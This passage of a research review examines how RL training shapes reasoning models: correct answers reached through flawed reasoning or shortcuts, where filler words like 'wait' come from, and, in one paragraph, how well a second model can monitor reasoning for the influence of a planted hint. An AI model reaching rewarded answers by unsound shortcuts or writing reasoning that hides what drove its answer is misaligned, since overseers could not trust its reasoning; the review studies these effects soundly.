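Their measurements do show an early improvement. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance of solving a problem at least once in $K$ attempts. Their CoT-Pass@K counts a correct answer only if a second model finds no error in the reasoning. With enough attempts, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on Pass@K, but the trained version kept a higher CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every $K$ up to 1,024.

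In a repeat of the training, the new measure improved from the earliest checkpoints. In another test, fine-tuning the original model on reasoning from later stages of training produced better models than using reasoning from earlier stages, even when the later reasoning contained errors.

Some flawed reasoning remained, however. After 400 steps, the policy almost always answered correctly on most of the training questions examined, but typically only about 70% of those correct answers had sound reasoning. When every completion in a group is correct, all advantages are zero, so training can no longer remove the remaining flaws.

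*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found less improvement. Before reinforcement learning, 20–40% of correct answers from three models contained flawed reasoning. During training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this share stayed near 30% while accuracy rose, so correct answers with flawed reasoning grew at about the same rate as those with sound reasoning. Treating the flawed ones as failures slowed early progress but led to higher accuracy later, which suggests that guesses and shortcuts help a model while it is weak. Because these guesses and shortcuts did produce the rewarded answers, their growth isn't spurious reinforcement.

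The two studies used different models, questions and judges. The difference in judges may matter most, because Ding and colleagues found that many models flag trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

### How useless text gets into a finished model

A finished model doesn't reveal how its useless text got there. The table lists four possible histories and the observations that would distinguish them.

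| History | Checkpoints from one run | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Present at the start, with no push | The text stays about as common | Little change in any run |
| Useful early, idle later | Removing the text hurts early checkpoints but not late ones | The same sequence each time |
| Random drift | Irregular changes, or an apparent trend | Rises in some runs and falls in others |
| Rose with something useful | The text and the useful trait rise together | A rise in most runs |

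Many reasoning models write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and they often inherit the word from their base models. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the models still almost never used "wait". In OLMo-3, the word first became common during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, when its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens.

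The 17 models are weak evidence against the common claim, because training can't reinforce a word that the policy never samples. They do show that a word in a finished model need not come from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can still make an inherited word more frequent. In one OLMo-3 run, "wait" rose from 4.9 to 17.0 per thousand tokens and ended at 12.4. A different GRPO recipe produced no such rise from the same base model, so outcome rewards alone are not enough to cause it.

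The word "wait" did have some use. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and checked whether the model reacted with "wait" or a similar word. After the OLMo-3 run, these words distinguished errors from correct steps better than before, but the model also used them more readily in general.

Researchers would have to test checkpoints with and without reasoning to find text that was useful early in training but later stopped being useful. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) did this every 50 steps in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*. Reasoning grew longer as accuracy improved, then became shorter, and the trained models stayed accurate without it. This fits the account in the LessWrong post, except that the reasoning shrank instead of persisting after it stopped being useful. The evidence is weak because the study pools its main results across models and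 tasks, and lists different models in its methods and results.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked a related property: how well a second model can tell from the reasoning whether something like a planted hint changed the answer. For models trained on mathematics, the score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and fell by 0.04 in the next 500. The early figure uses the best checkpoint of that period, which exaggerates the contrast. Xiong and colleagues link the gains to less varied output and more attention to the prompt rather than to greater reliance on the reasoning.

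The evidence on random drift is the weakest, because most of these studies use only one training run per setting. Kou and colleagues trained one small model with two seeds, and neither version used "wait" at the end of training. *Why2Speak* reports large differences between runs with the same training objective and warns against drawing conclusions from one run. Repeated runs are also needed for the exception among the 18 models, a version of Qwen3-4B that came to write "wait" 0.29 times per thousand tokens. It used the word mostly to correct itself, so the increase may have happened because the word was useful rather than by chance.

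Models seem to have learned to check answers that are already correct at the same time as they learned to do more useful checking. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and found the first sentence in each completion where the correct answer appeared. Words related to checking became more common both before and after that point. Early in training, successful completions also repeated their answers slightly more often than failed completions for the same prompt. Wei and colleagues conclude that GRPO reinforces the extra checking because the checking shares the credit given to the successful solution.

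A difference between whole completions doesn't establish this, because an earlier choice may lead to both success and repetition. Coupling may also explain the extra checking: the policy isn't given the correct answer, so a habit of checking that helps after wrong answers can carry over to right ones. The proposed remedy cuts the reasoning short soon after the correct answer and rewards the shorter version more. It reduced length without lowering accuracy, but it would do so whatever had caused the extra checking. To test whether training has strengthened the checking itself, researchers could compare how often the old and new policies keep checking after the same stored text, over several independent runs.
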